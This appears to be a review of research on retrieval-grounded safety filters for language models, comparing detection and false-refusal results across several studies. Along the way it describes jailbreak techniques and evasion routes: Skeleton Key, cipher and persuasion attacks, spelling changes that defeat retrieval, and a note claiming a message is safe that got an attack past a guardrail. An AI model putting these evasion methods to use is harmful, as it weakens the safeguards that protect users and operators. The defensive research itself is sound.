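Some libraries have a fixed size, so each new entry takes the place of an old one. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, study this case with MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's internal representations in a language model with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the model, MTK finds the k nearest benign references and counts the malicious ones that are closer than each of them. If mⱼ is the count for the j-th nearest benign reference, the layer's feature is

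r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) · Σ mⱼ

An anomaly detector then combines the features from all layers. Suppose k is 2, one malicious reference is closer to the prompt than the nearest benign one, and three are closer than the second nearest. The feature is 1.5 + (1 + 3)/2 = 3.5. If an operator replaces two of those three malicious references with prompts that resemble a different attack, leaving only the closest, the feature drops to 2.5 and the same prompt looks less suspicious.

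Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the malicious references with prompts in the style of a suffix attack, which adds a string of optimized characters to a harmful request. They kept the number and position of the references the same and recalibrated the threshold after each change. Detection of individual attack families changed substantially, and it could improve for one family while getting worse for others. An operator with a fixed-size library should therefore retest old attacks after adding references for a new one.

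The benign prompts used to set the threshold can also be a poor match for real users' prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to block 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions, the detector blocked 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

### When irrelevant entries are worse than none

Theory doesn't establish how much irrelevant entries harm a filter with a reading model. Class-RAG's results allow a comparison that Chen and colleagues don't make. In a separate experiment, they varied how many entries the model reads, always with equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones.

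| What the model reads | I2P++, plain prompts | I2P++, average | UD, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four entries from the CoPro library | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| No entries | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.932 |
| Two entries from the full library | 0.795 | 0.632 | 0.965 |
| Four entries from the full library | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.974 |
| Eight entries from the full library | 0.839 | 0.721 | 0.980 |

On all nine versions of I2P++ and all nine versions of UD, Class-RAG did better with no entries than with entries from the wrong dataset.

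The two experiments look comparable. Their results for four entries from the full library match to the last digit on every version of both test sets, so they evidently used the same test data and library. Chen and colleagues describe changing the number of entries only at evaluation, though they might have retrained the model for each number. If they didn't, the model was trained only on prompts with four entries and still ranked prompts better without them.

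Class-RAG's balanced mix of safe and unsafe entries did not prevent this loss. The first two rows of the table differ too much for irrelevant safe and unsafe entries to have simply cancelled out. The model evidently gives weight to whatever entries it is given, and when Chen and colleagues reversed the labels in the library, most of the model's verdicts on safe prompts reversed too.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in five language models used as guardrails: three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful queries twice, once with the query alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages on related topics added. The passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 changed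 the most verdicts, 24%, and about nine in ten of those changes were for the worse, so the share of harmful queries it missed rose by roughly 19 percentage points.

A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. Random passages caused fewer changes than related ones in three of the guardrails and more in the other two, so using irrelevant passages does not prevent the problem. On 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous, the guardrails changed about 14% of their verdicts, and two thirds of those changes were corrections. Harmless text seems to push the guardrails toward "safe" whatever the query, so they wrongly refuse fewer harmless queries but also catch fewer harmful ones.

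She and her colleagues tried telling the guardrails to ignore the passages. This reduced the number of changed verdicts in three of the five guardrails, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. Wikipedia passages carry no safety labels, and nobody had trained these guardrails to use references, so the results may not carry over to a safety library. Still, these results and the Class-RAG comparison favor a filter that gives its model no entries when it finds none that are relevant, as Xiang and colleagues' does, over one that always supplies the nearest entries.

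### Altered spelling

Class-RAG's altered test sets show how the filter performs when the library covers the right content but in a different form from the prompts. Chen and colleagues disguised the test prompts and left the library entries in ordinary spelling.

| Change to the I2P++ prompts | CoPro library | With 1,691 matching entries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.791 | 0.562 |
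| Typos | 0.211 | 0.742 | 0.531 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.165 | 0.549 | 0.384 |
| Extra spaces | 0.249 | 0.601 | 0.352 |
| Punctuation inside words | 0.183 | 0.318 | 0.135 |

Adding punctuation inside words removes about three quarters of the benefit of the new entries. The language model can handle such text, since Class-RAG still scores 1.000 on CoPro prompts with the same change. More likely, the search fails because the encoder gives the altered words an unusual embedding, so the filter retrieves entries that have little to do with the prompt.

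One of the paper's examples is a harmless caption about a clock tower, with spaces scattered through the words. The four retrieved entries describe two old men, a dancer at a festival and a giggling child. The library may have held nothing closer, or the spaces may have kept a closer entry from being retrieved. One of the four also has an error message instead of an explanation.

Retrieving more entries helps with some of these changes. For prompts with extra spaces, the score rises from 0.515 with two entries to 0.673 with eight, while the score for plain prompts rises only from 0.795 to 0.839. When the search is unreliable, a longer list is more likely to include a useful entry.

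### Short entries and long inputs

kNNGuard, which votes among 100 stored prompts, has a different problem with form. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, designed it to compare prompts in two ways. One branch uses a sentence encoder, and the other uses activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads the prompt. The activation branch holds a separate vote at several layers and gives more weight to layers that separate the stored safe and unsafe prompts well. The filter then favors whichever branch is more confident.

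Mindgard, the security company that helped develop the filter, reports in its announcement *kNNGuard* (2026) that the 100-entry library takes about 8 seconds to build and a library of 13,854 prompts takes about 7 minutes. The announcement recommends the smaller library but doesn't compare the accuracy of the two.

Ronchetti tested the filter on Aegis 2.0, a content moderation dataset, with two language models. When the library held only prompts of up to 256 tokens, the activation branch averaged an AUROC of 0.742 on inputs of similar length and 0.554 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens. Activations shift as a text gets longer, so long inputs are far from every stored prompt. The AUROC on these inputs is close to chance, as theory predicts when the filter is forced to take a vote among distant neighbors.

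Ronchetti then changed the library and, finally, how the filter reads long inputs. The scores below are for inputs longer than 1,000 tokens.

| Set-up | Activation branch | Embedding branch | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short entries only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Half short and half long entries | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate library of long entries | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate library, new encoder and window pooling | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

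Window pooling helps the filter catch harmful passages it would otherwise miss in a long document. The filter scores the activations at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores. The separate library accounts for 0.168 of the activation branch's total gain of 0.274, and window pooling accounts for the other 0.106. The combined score is best without the last step, because the new encoder does worse than the old one on these inputs.

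The embedding branch also improves with long entries. Its original encoder processes only the first 256 tokens of any text, so length alone can't explain the gain. Long prompts probably also differ from short ones in content and format, and the long entries cover those differences.

Mixing short and long entries in one library lowered the combined score on short inputs from 0.810 to 0.791 with one model and from 0.746 to 0.700 with the other. Ronchetti attributes the drop to kNNGuard rescaling activations by the average of the whole library. The mixed library also has only half as many short entries, which may explain part of the drop.

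### When the encoder lacks the signal

Ronchetti's other test is hallucination detection, in which the filter judges whether a passage supports an answer. The embedding branch stays near chance at every input length, with AUROC between about 0.46 and 0.56. Long entries don't help, and neither does an encoder that reads the whole text. A right and a wrong answer to the same question about the same passage have almost identical embeddings, so comparing them with the nearest entries doesn't reveal which is right.

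A larger library can't help if the embeddings carry no information about whether an answer is right or wrong. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the best possible classifier using those embeddings has an error rate R* of 50%. Cover and Hart's nearest-neighbor limit, 2R*(1 − R*), is then also 50%, even with unlimited entries.

The activation branch has some of the missing information, because the language model reads the passage and the answer together. It scores above 0.99 on short inputs. On inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, it improves from 0.710 to 0.853 when the library mixes short and long entries, but it never scores above 0.607 on longer inputs. Differences in subject matter may explain part of this decline, since Ronchetti took the short entries from one source dataset and the long ones from two others.

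HoloAegis seems to contradict the result for embeddings. Li, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.770 on the same benchmark (HaluBench) with 30 centers per label and 0.828 with 300, using only a sentence encoder. The results may differ because the two experiments separate library and test data differently. Ronchetti removed every test example that shared a passage or question with the library, while Li, Liu and colleagues describe only separate training and test splits. HaluBench also combines six source datasets. If wrong answers are more common in some of them, an encoder can score above chance by recognizing the source.

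### Entries in another language

*RAG and Recall* (Mnassri, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) presents HS-RAG, a hate speech detector whose library has about 18,000 posts each in English, French and Arabic, plus some Wikipedia text. A multilingual encoder finds the entries nearest to a post, and Llama 3 8B uses them to classify it. The scores below are weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes, weighted by class size.

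| Test language | Llama 3 without retrieval | HS-RAG | Llama 3 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.640 | 0.692 | 0.765 |
| French | 0.598 | 0.762 | 0.806 |
| Arabic | 0.453 | 0.892 | 0.939 |

The large gain in Arabic is misleading. Only about 4% of the Arabic test posts are hateful, and the fine-tuned model scores 0.939 by labeling nearly everything non-hateful. Its F1 on hateful posts is zero. HS-RAG finds some of them, with an F1 of 0.18, but its high overall score comes mostly from the non-hateful posts.

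The search often crosses languages. Mnassri and colleagues found that it returned more French entries than English ones for English posts (828 against 545), but almost no English entries for Arabic posts (12, against 959 Arabic and 398 French). A library without English entries might therefore still have useful entries for English posts, while one with only English entries might have few for Arabic posts. These counts don't show whether entries in other languages led to correct verdicts. Retrieval helped least on English posts, where such entries were most common. Mnassri and colleagues also never removed a language from the library, so the experiment can't directly measure the effect of a missing language.

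The language an encoder was trained on may matter less than the language of the library. HoloAegis uses an encoder trained on English, but with a library of Chinese examples it detected Chinese fraud messages with an AUROC of 0.975. However, fraud messages may be unusually easy to recognize by their vocabulary, and Li, Liu and colleagues did not run the same test with an English library.

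## Experiments with attacks and harm categories left out of the library

When a filter catches an attack that its library lacks, an entry about another attack may have applied, or the filter's language model may have detected the harm based on its training. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they also test the filter with an empty library. Choi and colleagues reported the most detailed experiments with withheld attacks. They designed their filter, MEMBRANE, so that an entry about one attack would also apply to others.

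### Entries organized by attack strategy

Each MEMBRANE entry contains conditions for blocking and allowing prompts, and records an attack's strategy, the action it requests and the kind of harm it aims at. A language model writes the entry from a harmful prompt and a benign counterpart. The model is instructed to title the entry by strategy and leave out the topic. In one example, the filter let through a prompt that posed as research on the wildlife trade and asked where traffickers sell ivory undetected. The model then classified the prompt under persuasion.

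For each new pair of prompts, a planning model decides whether to create, revise or delete an entry, or do nothing. It should create an entry only if no retrieved entry covers the pattern, so one broad entry may cover several persuasion prompts on different topics.

Choi and colleagues test the filter on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests to chatbots, and AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. For HarmBench, they build the library from 80 pairs of harmful requests and benign counterparts, freeze it, and test the filter on 320 other pairs. For AgentHarm, they use 32 pairs to build the library and 176 to test the filter. In the main experiment, the library has entries on the attack methods, and only the requests are new. The filter catches between 78% (PAP) and 100% (FlipAttack) of harmful HarmBench prompts, depending on the attack, and its false refusal rate stays between 2.9%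 and 6.1%.

A few examples provide most of the benefit. On HarmBench, seven pairs raise guardrail F1 by 20 points over an empty library, and 80 pairs raise it by 32.6. On AgentHarm, eight pairs provide 7.3 points of the eventual 10.7-point gain. Later examples of a known strategy mostly refine existing entries, which may be why they add less.

### Transfer from one attack to another

Choi and colleagues measured transfer by building a separate library from each of the six attack methods and testing it on the other five. The table also includes the filter's scores with an empty library, which come from another of their experiments.

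| Library | F1 on HarmBench | F1 on AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| Built from a different attack | 80.8 | 69.5 |
| Built from the same attack | 92.8 | 79.0 |

They summarize the result as retaining 87% of F1 on HarmBench and 88% on AgentHarm. These percentages make the transfer look better than it is, because an empty library would "retain" 65% and 91% by the same calculation. On HarmBench, entries about a different attack raise F1 by 20.3 points, about 63% of the 32.3-point gain from entries about the same attack, but on AgentHarm they don't raise it at all.

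The comparison is approximate because the empty-library scores come from a later version of the filter and average over plain harmful requests as well as the six attacks. Plain requests are probably easier to catch. If the filter scored 90 on them with an empty library, its average on the six AgentHarm attacks alone would be about 68, close to the 69.5 for a library built from a different attack. Either way, a library built from one attack clearly helps against others on HarmBench, but helps little or not at all on AgentHarm.

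A library built from FlipAttack and tested on PAP gives one of the weakest results on HarmBench. FlipAttack scrambles text and PAP uses persuasion, so entries about one are little help in detecting the other. On AgentHarm, libraries built from any other attack do badly on PAP. The difficulty of detecting PAP may explain this more than poor transfer does, since the filter's F1 on PAP is only 60.5 even in the main experiment.

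An attack method can also use several strategies. PAIR rewrites a request until a version works, and that version may use role play or persuasion. One PAIR prompt in the paper casts the model as an ancient scribe who must reconstruct a lost chapter of a novel, and its entry is filed under role play. A library built from PAIR may therefore already contain entries that apply to TAP or PAP. The same language model also generated all six attacks, so shared phrasing could explain some of the transfer.

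### One attack withheld at a time

A more realistic test leaves out one attack and builds the library from the other five. Choi and colleagues did this with smaller libraries, built from 28 pairs for HarmBench and 8 for AgentHarm. They then ran the filter on a stream of prompts that used the withheld attack, once with the library frozen and once with the library updated after each decision.

In the next table, "stopped" means that the filter blocked the prompt or, on AgentHarm only, that the agent refused it. The first column of results comes from the main experiment, which used larger libraries.

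| Attack | Stopped, attack in library | Stopped, attack withheld | Stopped, after updates | False refusals, attack withheld | False refusals, after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench** | | | | | |
| PAIR | 84.0% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| PAP | 77.7% | 53.4% | 73.0% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| TAP | 91.8% | 84.1% | 92.0% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 99.7% | 86.6% | 96.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
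| FlipAttack | 100.0% | 85.0% | 99.3% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 79.5% | 67.2% | 79.3% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| **AgentHarm** | | | | | |
| PAIR | 55.7% | 58.0% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| PAP | 46.8% | 26.1% | 65.5% | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| TAP | 73.7% | 72.2% | 85.7% | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 88.1% | 68.8% | 98.2% | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| FlipAttack | 99.1% | 67.0% | 93.5% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 57.2% | 46.6% | 60.1% | 4.5% | 9.4% |

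Withholding PAIR from the library makes almost no difference, and withholding TAP makes little. The two attacks search in similar ways, so when one is missing, the library still has entries on the other. None of the other five attacks closely resembles FlipAttack, and withholding it lowers the share of attacks stopped by 15 percentage points on HarmBench and 32 on AgentHarm. Withholding PAP lowers the share by more than 20 points on both.

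Part of the loss could come from the smaller libraries, but on AgentHarm most of it seems to come from the missing attack. A library built from eight pairs scored about 79 in the size experiment, while libraries of that size averaged 68.8 without the tested attack.

Averages over the six attacks show what the entries about other attacks contribute. The empty-library row has the same limitations as before.

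| Library | HarmBench: stopped | HarmBench: false refusals | AgentHarm: stopped | AgentHarm: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 47% | 4.3% | 64% | 14.3% |
| Five other attacks | 77% | 3.4% | 56% | 6.4% |
| Five other attacks, then updates | 87% | 4.5% | 80% | 13.8% |

On HarmBench, entries about other attacks help the filter catch far more harmful prompts without blocking more harmless ones. On AgentHarm, they make the filter more permissive, so it blocks fewer harmless tasks but also misses more harmful ones. When an entry's blocking conditions don't fit because they describe a different attack, the model may give too much weight to the entry's allowing conditions. She et al. saw a similar shift when they gave guardrails harmless Wikipedia passages.

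### Updates while the attack is under way

In the version with updates, the filter decides on each prompt before any model uses that prompt to change the library. By the end of the stream, F1 had improved for 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and benchmark. It was nearly unchanged for PAIR on HarmBench. PAP had the largest gains, with 13.4 points on HarmBench and 32.2 on AgentHarm.

False refusals also rose in 11 of the 12 streams. On AgentHarm, they rose from 5.1% to 17.0% in the PAP stream and from 8.0% to 17.6% in the FlipAttack stream. The average false refusal rate after the updates is 13.8%, close to the 14.3% for an empty library, so the updates cancel most of the reduction from the original entries. But the share of attacks the filter stops is 16 percentage points higher than it would be with no library.

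The streams are easier for the filter than real traffic would be. Half of the prompts use the withheld attack, which gives the library hundreds of relevant examples in quick succession, and the benchmark supplies a benign counterpart for each. An operator would have to find the new attack among ordinary messages and write the counterparts. The results also measure the filter at the end of the stream, so they leave out many of the attacks that got through earlier.

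A separate language model judges which decisions were wrong, without access to the benchmark's labels. Its mistakes seem to have little effect on the final F1, which changed by at most 1.6 points for any attack when Choi and colleagues replaced its judgments with the true labels on HarmBench.

### New variants of a stored attack

A library may hold an attack but not the variant that someone uses next. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this smaller gap in *Rapid Response* (2024), using six jailbreak strategies and models that are now old. For the cipher attack, the stored examples used numerical character codes or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and the unseen variant used Morse code. For ReNeLLM, the stored examples hid the request in a table or a Python script, and the unseen variant hid it in a paragraph to complete.

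The defenses could learn from as few as one successful example of each strategy. A language model generated up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and every defense could use them. The retrieval defense found the five stored jailbreaks most similar to a prompt and gave them to Llama Guard 2 as examples. Another defense fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the same jailbreaks and an equal number of benign prompts.

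With one example per strategy, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the stored attacks and by 93.6% on the variants. It beat the retrieval defense on both and raised refusals of ordinary prompts the least. Retrieval still helped against the variants, where its performance dropped less than that of two simpler defenses, one that used text patterns and one that trained a basic classifier on the embeddings. A model that reads the retrieved examples can probably recognize a trick in a new form better than a classifier that receives only the embedding.

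With fine-tuning, the average attack success rate over stored attacks and variants was 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with them. Fine-tuning can learn from thousands of imitations at once, while the retrieval defense shows its model only five.

The comparison also favored fine-tuning because Peng and colleagues adjusted the fine-tuned model's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, but describe no such adjustment for the retrieval defense. Choi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with withheld attacks and got a different result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, MEMBRANE's model, on the same examples that went into the library.

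| Filter on withheld HarmBench attacks | Average detection rate | False refusals, range over attacks | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 99% | 17.5% to 20.4% | 88.9 |
| MEMBRANE, frozen library | 77% | 2.5% to 5.0% | 84.8 |
| MEMBRANE, after updates | 87% | 3.6% to 5.4% | 90.9 |

The fine-tuned model catches nearly all attacks, whichever one is missing from its training data. Choi and colleagues conclude that it has become quicker to refuse but has not learned to recognize the withheld attacks. Other tests support this conclusion. Models fine-tuned this way refused 52.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 94.1% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, which look dangerous but are harmless. A higher threshold might have reduced these refusals, so neither study shows which method would catch more withheld attacks at the same false refusal rate.

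### Do new attacks recombine old ones?

MEMBRANE is designed on the assumption that most new attacks recombine a limited set of techniques. Choi and colleagues cite Dabas and colleagues (2026), who reconstructed unseen attacks from small combinations of techniques found in earlier ones. If the assumption is right, a small library of strategies could cover attacks that nobody has written yet.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) offers indirect support. It extracts a vector from a model's internal activations on one class of jailbreaks and uses it to make quite different kinds less effective. This suggests that many jailbreaks exploit a common mechanism inside the model, and the study finds evidence that successful ones make a prompt seem less harmful to the model. But a retrieval-grounded filter searches text embeddings, which may not reveal such an internal mechanism, and a jailbreak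 that disguises harm from the target model could also disguise it from the model that reads the retrieved entries.

The developers of SESG, another safety filter, doubt that memory-based filters generalize well to variants. Choi and colleagues similarly criticize earlier libraries for coverage tied to the surface forms of stored attacks. They show that the form of the entries matters. On HarmBench, storing past prompts with their verdicts raised F1 from 60.5 to 71.5, while storing descriptions of strategies, even without the benign side, raised it to 85.0. On AgentHarm the two scored almost the same (75.9 and 76.1), because the strategy descriptions caught more attacks but more than doubled false refusals.

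In that comparison, the library already covered the attacks being tested. Showing that strategy descriptions transfer better than stored prompts would require repeating the withheld-attack experiment with a library of raw prompts, and Choi and colleagues do not report doing this.

AutoDAN-Turbo is the closest to a direct test of recombination, because it builds its prompts by mixing techniques. With a library built from the other five attacks, the filter detects it at the second-lowest rate of the six withheld attacks on both benchmarks. That library should have handled it well if covering the individual techniques were enough. Even when the library includes AutoDAN-Turbo, the filter misses about a fifth of its prompts on HarmBench. The claim about recombination could still be true of the attacks themselves, because a filter can fail to find the right entries for a mixed prompt or fail to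 notice that several of them apply in part.

The reading model's ability also limits what a library can do. When Choi and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with the 4-billion-parameter one, F1 fell from 87.4 to 25.9 on AutoDAN-Turbo and from 85.0 to 49.4 on PAP. The smaller model was also the attackers' target and seems to have written the library entries, so the fall has several possible causes. With the 32-billion-parameter version, F1 on the two attacks rose to 93.4 and 90.7. Results on withheld attacks with one reading model may therefore be a poor guide to how the same design performs with another.

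### Missing harm categories

There is much less evidence on harm categories than on attacks. A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that deletes whole categories from a retrieval library and reports both detection and false refusals. MEMBRANE doesn't test this either, even though its entries are meant to work across topics. It tests on new requests but holds out no category, so the library may well contain other cybercrime examples when the filter meets a new cybercrime request.

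Kang and Li (2024), in *R2-Guard*, describe a test on "unseen safety categories", though their filter has no retrieval library. It runs a separate classifier for each category and combines the results with logical rules, such as "if a message involves self-harm, it is unsafe". To do so, it considers every combination of true and false for the categories and for "unsafe", and gives each combination a weight:

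weight = (probability of the combination according to the classifiers) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

The final score is the share of the total weight that belongs to combinations where "unsafe" is true.

For example, suppose a general classifier gives a message a 40% chance of being unsafe, a self-harm classifier gives it a 90% chance of involving self-harm, and the rule has a weight of 2. Only the combination in which the message involves self-harm but is safe breaks the rule. The filter multiplies the weights of the other three combinations by e², or about 7.4, which makes the final score 0.75. Without a self-harm classifier, the score would stay at 0.40, and a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would let the message through.

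Kang and Li test a filter that starts with a classifier for hate, then add classifiers for sexual content, harassment and violence, each with matching rules. The filter reaches a high AUPRC on the categories added so far. An operator can therefore add a missing category without retraining the whole system, although each addition needs a new classifier. The test gives little evidence of how the filter performs on a category before it is added, and Kang and Li report no false refusal rate.

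*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a retrieval library. Its filter protects models that accept both images and text, using a library of short concepts that GPT-4o wrote for each harm category, such as "data breaches" and "phishing attempts" for privacy. The researchers varied the number of concepts per category from 5 to 100. AUROC rose sharply between 5 and 15 concepts, leveled off up to 40, and then fell slightly. Every category stayed in the library, so this is another experiment on density, like the one with Class-RAG.

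JailDAM might still catch harm from a missing category. It uses an autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce the pattern of similarities between safe inputs and the stored concepts, and flags an input when the network reproduces its pattern badly. A request from a missing category could have an unusual pattern and be flagged, but so could a harmless request on an unfamiliar topic. Nian and colleagues also let the filter replace its least-used concepts as test inputs arrived, which raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11 on their three benchmarks.

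Classifiers can sometimes recognize new categories with no library at all. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removes risk topics from a classifier's training data and checks whether the classifier still labels prompts on those topics as unsafe. In three of four cases, it did about as well as when trained on all topics. A retrieval-grounded filter with a capable reading model may therefore still catch harms in a category missing from its library, because of the model's existing knowledge. The test used only harmful prompts, so the classifier could have done well partly by tending to label any unfamiliar topic as unsafe.

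An experiment on a retrieval library would need to separate the effect of a missing category from the effect of having fewer entries. If the missing category were fraud, researchers could test the same filter with the full library, with all fraud entries deleted, with an equal number of entries deleted at random, and with no entries. The random deletion would show how much of the loss comes from having a smaller library, and the empty library would show what the model can do alone. The test set would need both harmful and harmless questions about fraud, since deleting the fraud entries also removes the examples the filter uses to decide which questions about fraud to allow.

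## Experiments that add examples after a new attack appears

An operator who learns of a new attack can add examples of it to the library without retraining a model. Most experiments with such updates assume that someone has already noticed the attack, and measure how many examples the filter needs to catch it. In a few, the filter itself has to find the attacks it misses, which is much harder.

### Fixed examples against an unseen attack

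Safety Context Retrieval supplies stored refusals to the model that answers the user, not to a separate judge, so the entries influence the answer directly. Chen and colleagues, who designed the method, first tested whether one fixed set of examples could protect a model against every attack. They tried two sets against Skeleton Key, an attack in which the attacker asks the model to amend its safety rules. The table gives the attack success rate on three small open models.

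| Examples in front of the message | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 42.9% | 65.3% | 53.4% |
| Standard fixed set | 32.6% | 48.0% | 41.2% | 40.6% |
| Fixed set of ReNeLLM attacks | 38.8% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| Four retrieved from a library with 100 Skeleton Key entries | 10.2% | 32.6% | 18.4% | 20.4% |

The fixed sets lowered the average attack success rate by only 11 to 13 percentage points. The set built from ReNeLLM attacks did no better than the standard one, so examples of refusing one kind of attack helped little against another. On Qwen, the standard set raised the success rate, but each result comes from only about 100 prompts, so a difference of five points could be chance. Retrieving examples of the right attack halved the average success rate again.

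### How many entries an attack needs

The model needs to read only a few examples. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests on Skeleton Key, ReNeLLM and an attack that translates the request into Marathi, the attacks' average success rate fell below 10% when the model read four examples of the matching attack before the message.

The library doesn't need many examples of a new attack. Among 50,000 other entries, 8 to 16 examples of Skeleton Key or ReNeLLM were enough for a reliable search. Sixteen entries are only 0.03% of such a library, but the search ranks entries by similarity, so dissimilar entries have little effect even in large numbers.

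In this test, the right entries were also easy to find. The ReNeLLM prompts that Chen and colleagues print open with nearly the same request to improve some Python code or a LaTeX table, and the Skeleton Key prompt includes a claim that it comes from a secure research environment. The original 50,000 entries are harmful requests without such framing, so they can resemble a test prompt only in topic. A library full of other jailbreaks, many with similar framing, would be a harder test. The new entries and the test prompts also come from the same collection, published by Peng and colleagues, so the figure of 8 to 16 applies to repeats of a known attack. A modified version may need more.

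An operator may have seen a new attack only once or twice. Chen and colleagues create more examples by applying the attack to a batch of other harmful requests and having a well-protected model write the refusals. This works for an attack that anyone can repeat by following set steps. When an attack depends on a long search against a particular model, as PAIR does, making more examples means running the search again.

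Retraining a classifier can take just as few examples. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updated a small classifier on one attack prompt at a time and tested it after each update on 50 other prompts from the same attack. Across ten attacks, the classifier needed between 2 and 38 updates to reach its best detection rate, with a median of 2. Llama Guard needed between 4 and 44, with a median of 4. Two attacks that wrap the request in a fixed script needed only two updates. Requests in Base64 (a text encoding) or in Zulu took longer, and detection often leveled off at a lower rate. Since a classifier can also learn from a handful of examples, the main advantage of a library is probably that entries are easy to add and remove.

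### When the right entries don't stop the attack

With 100 Skeleton Key entries in the library, the search almost always finds the right attack, but the attack still succeeds 20.4% of the time. Most of the remaining failures must therefore come from how the models use the entries. All three models used the same library and encoder, but the entries reduced successful attacks by 80% on Llama, 72% on Mistral and only 24% on Qwen.

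Retrieving more entries helps a little. The average success rate of Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM fell from 18.5% with two entries to 16.2% with four. On Qwen, however, Skeleton Key's rate rose from 34.7% with two entries to 43.9% with three, then fell to 32.6% with four. The paper also reports both 15% and 21% for ReNeLLM on Qwen with what seems to be the same set-up, so small differences in these results mean little.

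Skeleton Key may be hard to stop this way because the retrieved examples show the model refusing, while the user's message tells it to answer and add a warning. A separate judge may be harder to manipulate because it doesn't have to answer the user, but it can still follow instructions in the text it is judging. Peng and colleagues got one type of attack past Llama Guard 2 by adding a note that the message was safe.

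The other two attacks ended with lower success rates. ReNeLLM's rate fell from 58.3% to 9.7%, and the translation attack's fell from 13.3% to zero. A fixed set of examples had already reduced the translation attack's rate to 1.7%, so retrieval added little there.

Chen and colleagues don't report results for any of the three with the original 50,000 entries alone. Those entries can have a large effect. Without any added examples of PAIR or TAP, Safety Context Retrieval reduced PAIR's success rate from 33.3% to 15.9% and TAP's from 29.8% to 10.1%. Refusals of plain requests on similar topics evidently help against some jailbreaks, so the 100 new entries may account for only part of the improvement on Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM.

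Chen and colleagues did not measure refusals of benign prompts, though they call the method harmless to normal use. They tested coding, school mathematics and exam questions, which look nothing like attacks. Average scores on the mathematics and exam questions changed by about a point or less, while coding scores fell by 4.3 points on Llama and rose by 11.6 on Qwen. A better test would use harmless messages that resemble the new entries. Each ReNeLLM entry pairs an ordinary-looking request to improve code or a table with a refusal, and the library has no example of a model helping with a genuine request of this kind. A user's request to improve a LaTeX table could therefore reach the model alongside four refusals of nearly the same request.

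### A library that grows from public sources

*GuardrailAgent* describes a filter that looks for new attacks itself. It has three libraries, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, runs the checks.

| Library | Contents | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Jailbreaks from public datasets | About 2,400 | Comparison with the three entries most similar to the user's message |
| Materials | Summaries of research papers on attacks | 30 | Check for known strategies in messages that pass the first comparison |
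| Responses | Replies that jailbreaks have produced | About 900 | Comparison with the model's reply |

The filter searches for new datasets and papers at intervals the operator chooses and adds what it finds. With full libraries, it caught 93.1% of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, an old and weakly protected model, before the model answered. Also checking the replies raised this to 93.9%. The prompt library already contained PAIR prompts, and the materials covered most of the automated attacks in the test, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the filter catches new attacks.

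To measure the effect of library growth, the developers added the prompts and papers in 30 equal steps. The filter matched the other filters in the comparison after one or two steps and kept improving. If each step held an equal share of both prompts and papers, two steps would be about 160 prompts and two papers. As with Class-RAG's matching entries, the first additions seem to bring the largest gain. The results don't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the papers.

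In a separate comparison of the two checks, paper summaries alone were enough for strong detection of most attacks, but comparison with stored prompts worked better for PAIR and TAP. Choi and colleagues found that strategy descriptions usually contributed more to detection than stored prompts, but their entries come from specific attacks and include conditions for blocking. A summary of the PAIR paper explains how an attacker searches for a prompt, which may reveal little about what the finished prompt looks like.

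### Learning from missed attacks

GuardrailAgent also adds a message to its prompt library when the message passes the first two checks but the response check catches the reply. To test this feature alone, the developers started without the usual initial libraries and used no outside sources. They ran more than 1,400 attack prompts through the filter in each of three runs. With an empty library, the filter passed nearly every attack, and detection before the model answered was only 0.033. It rose to 0.800 after about 90 attack prompts.

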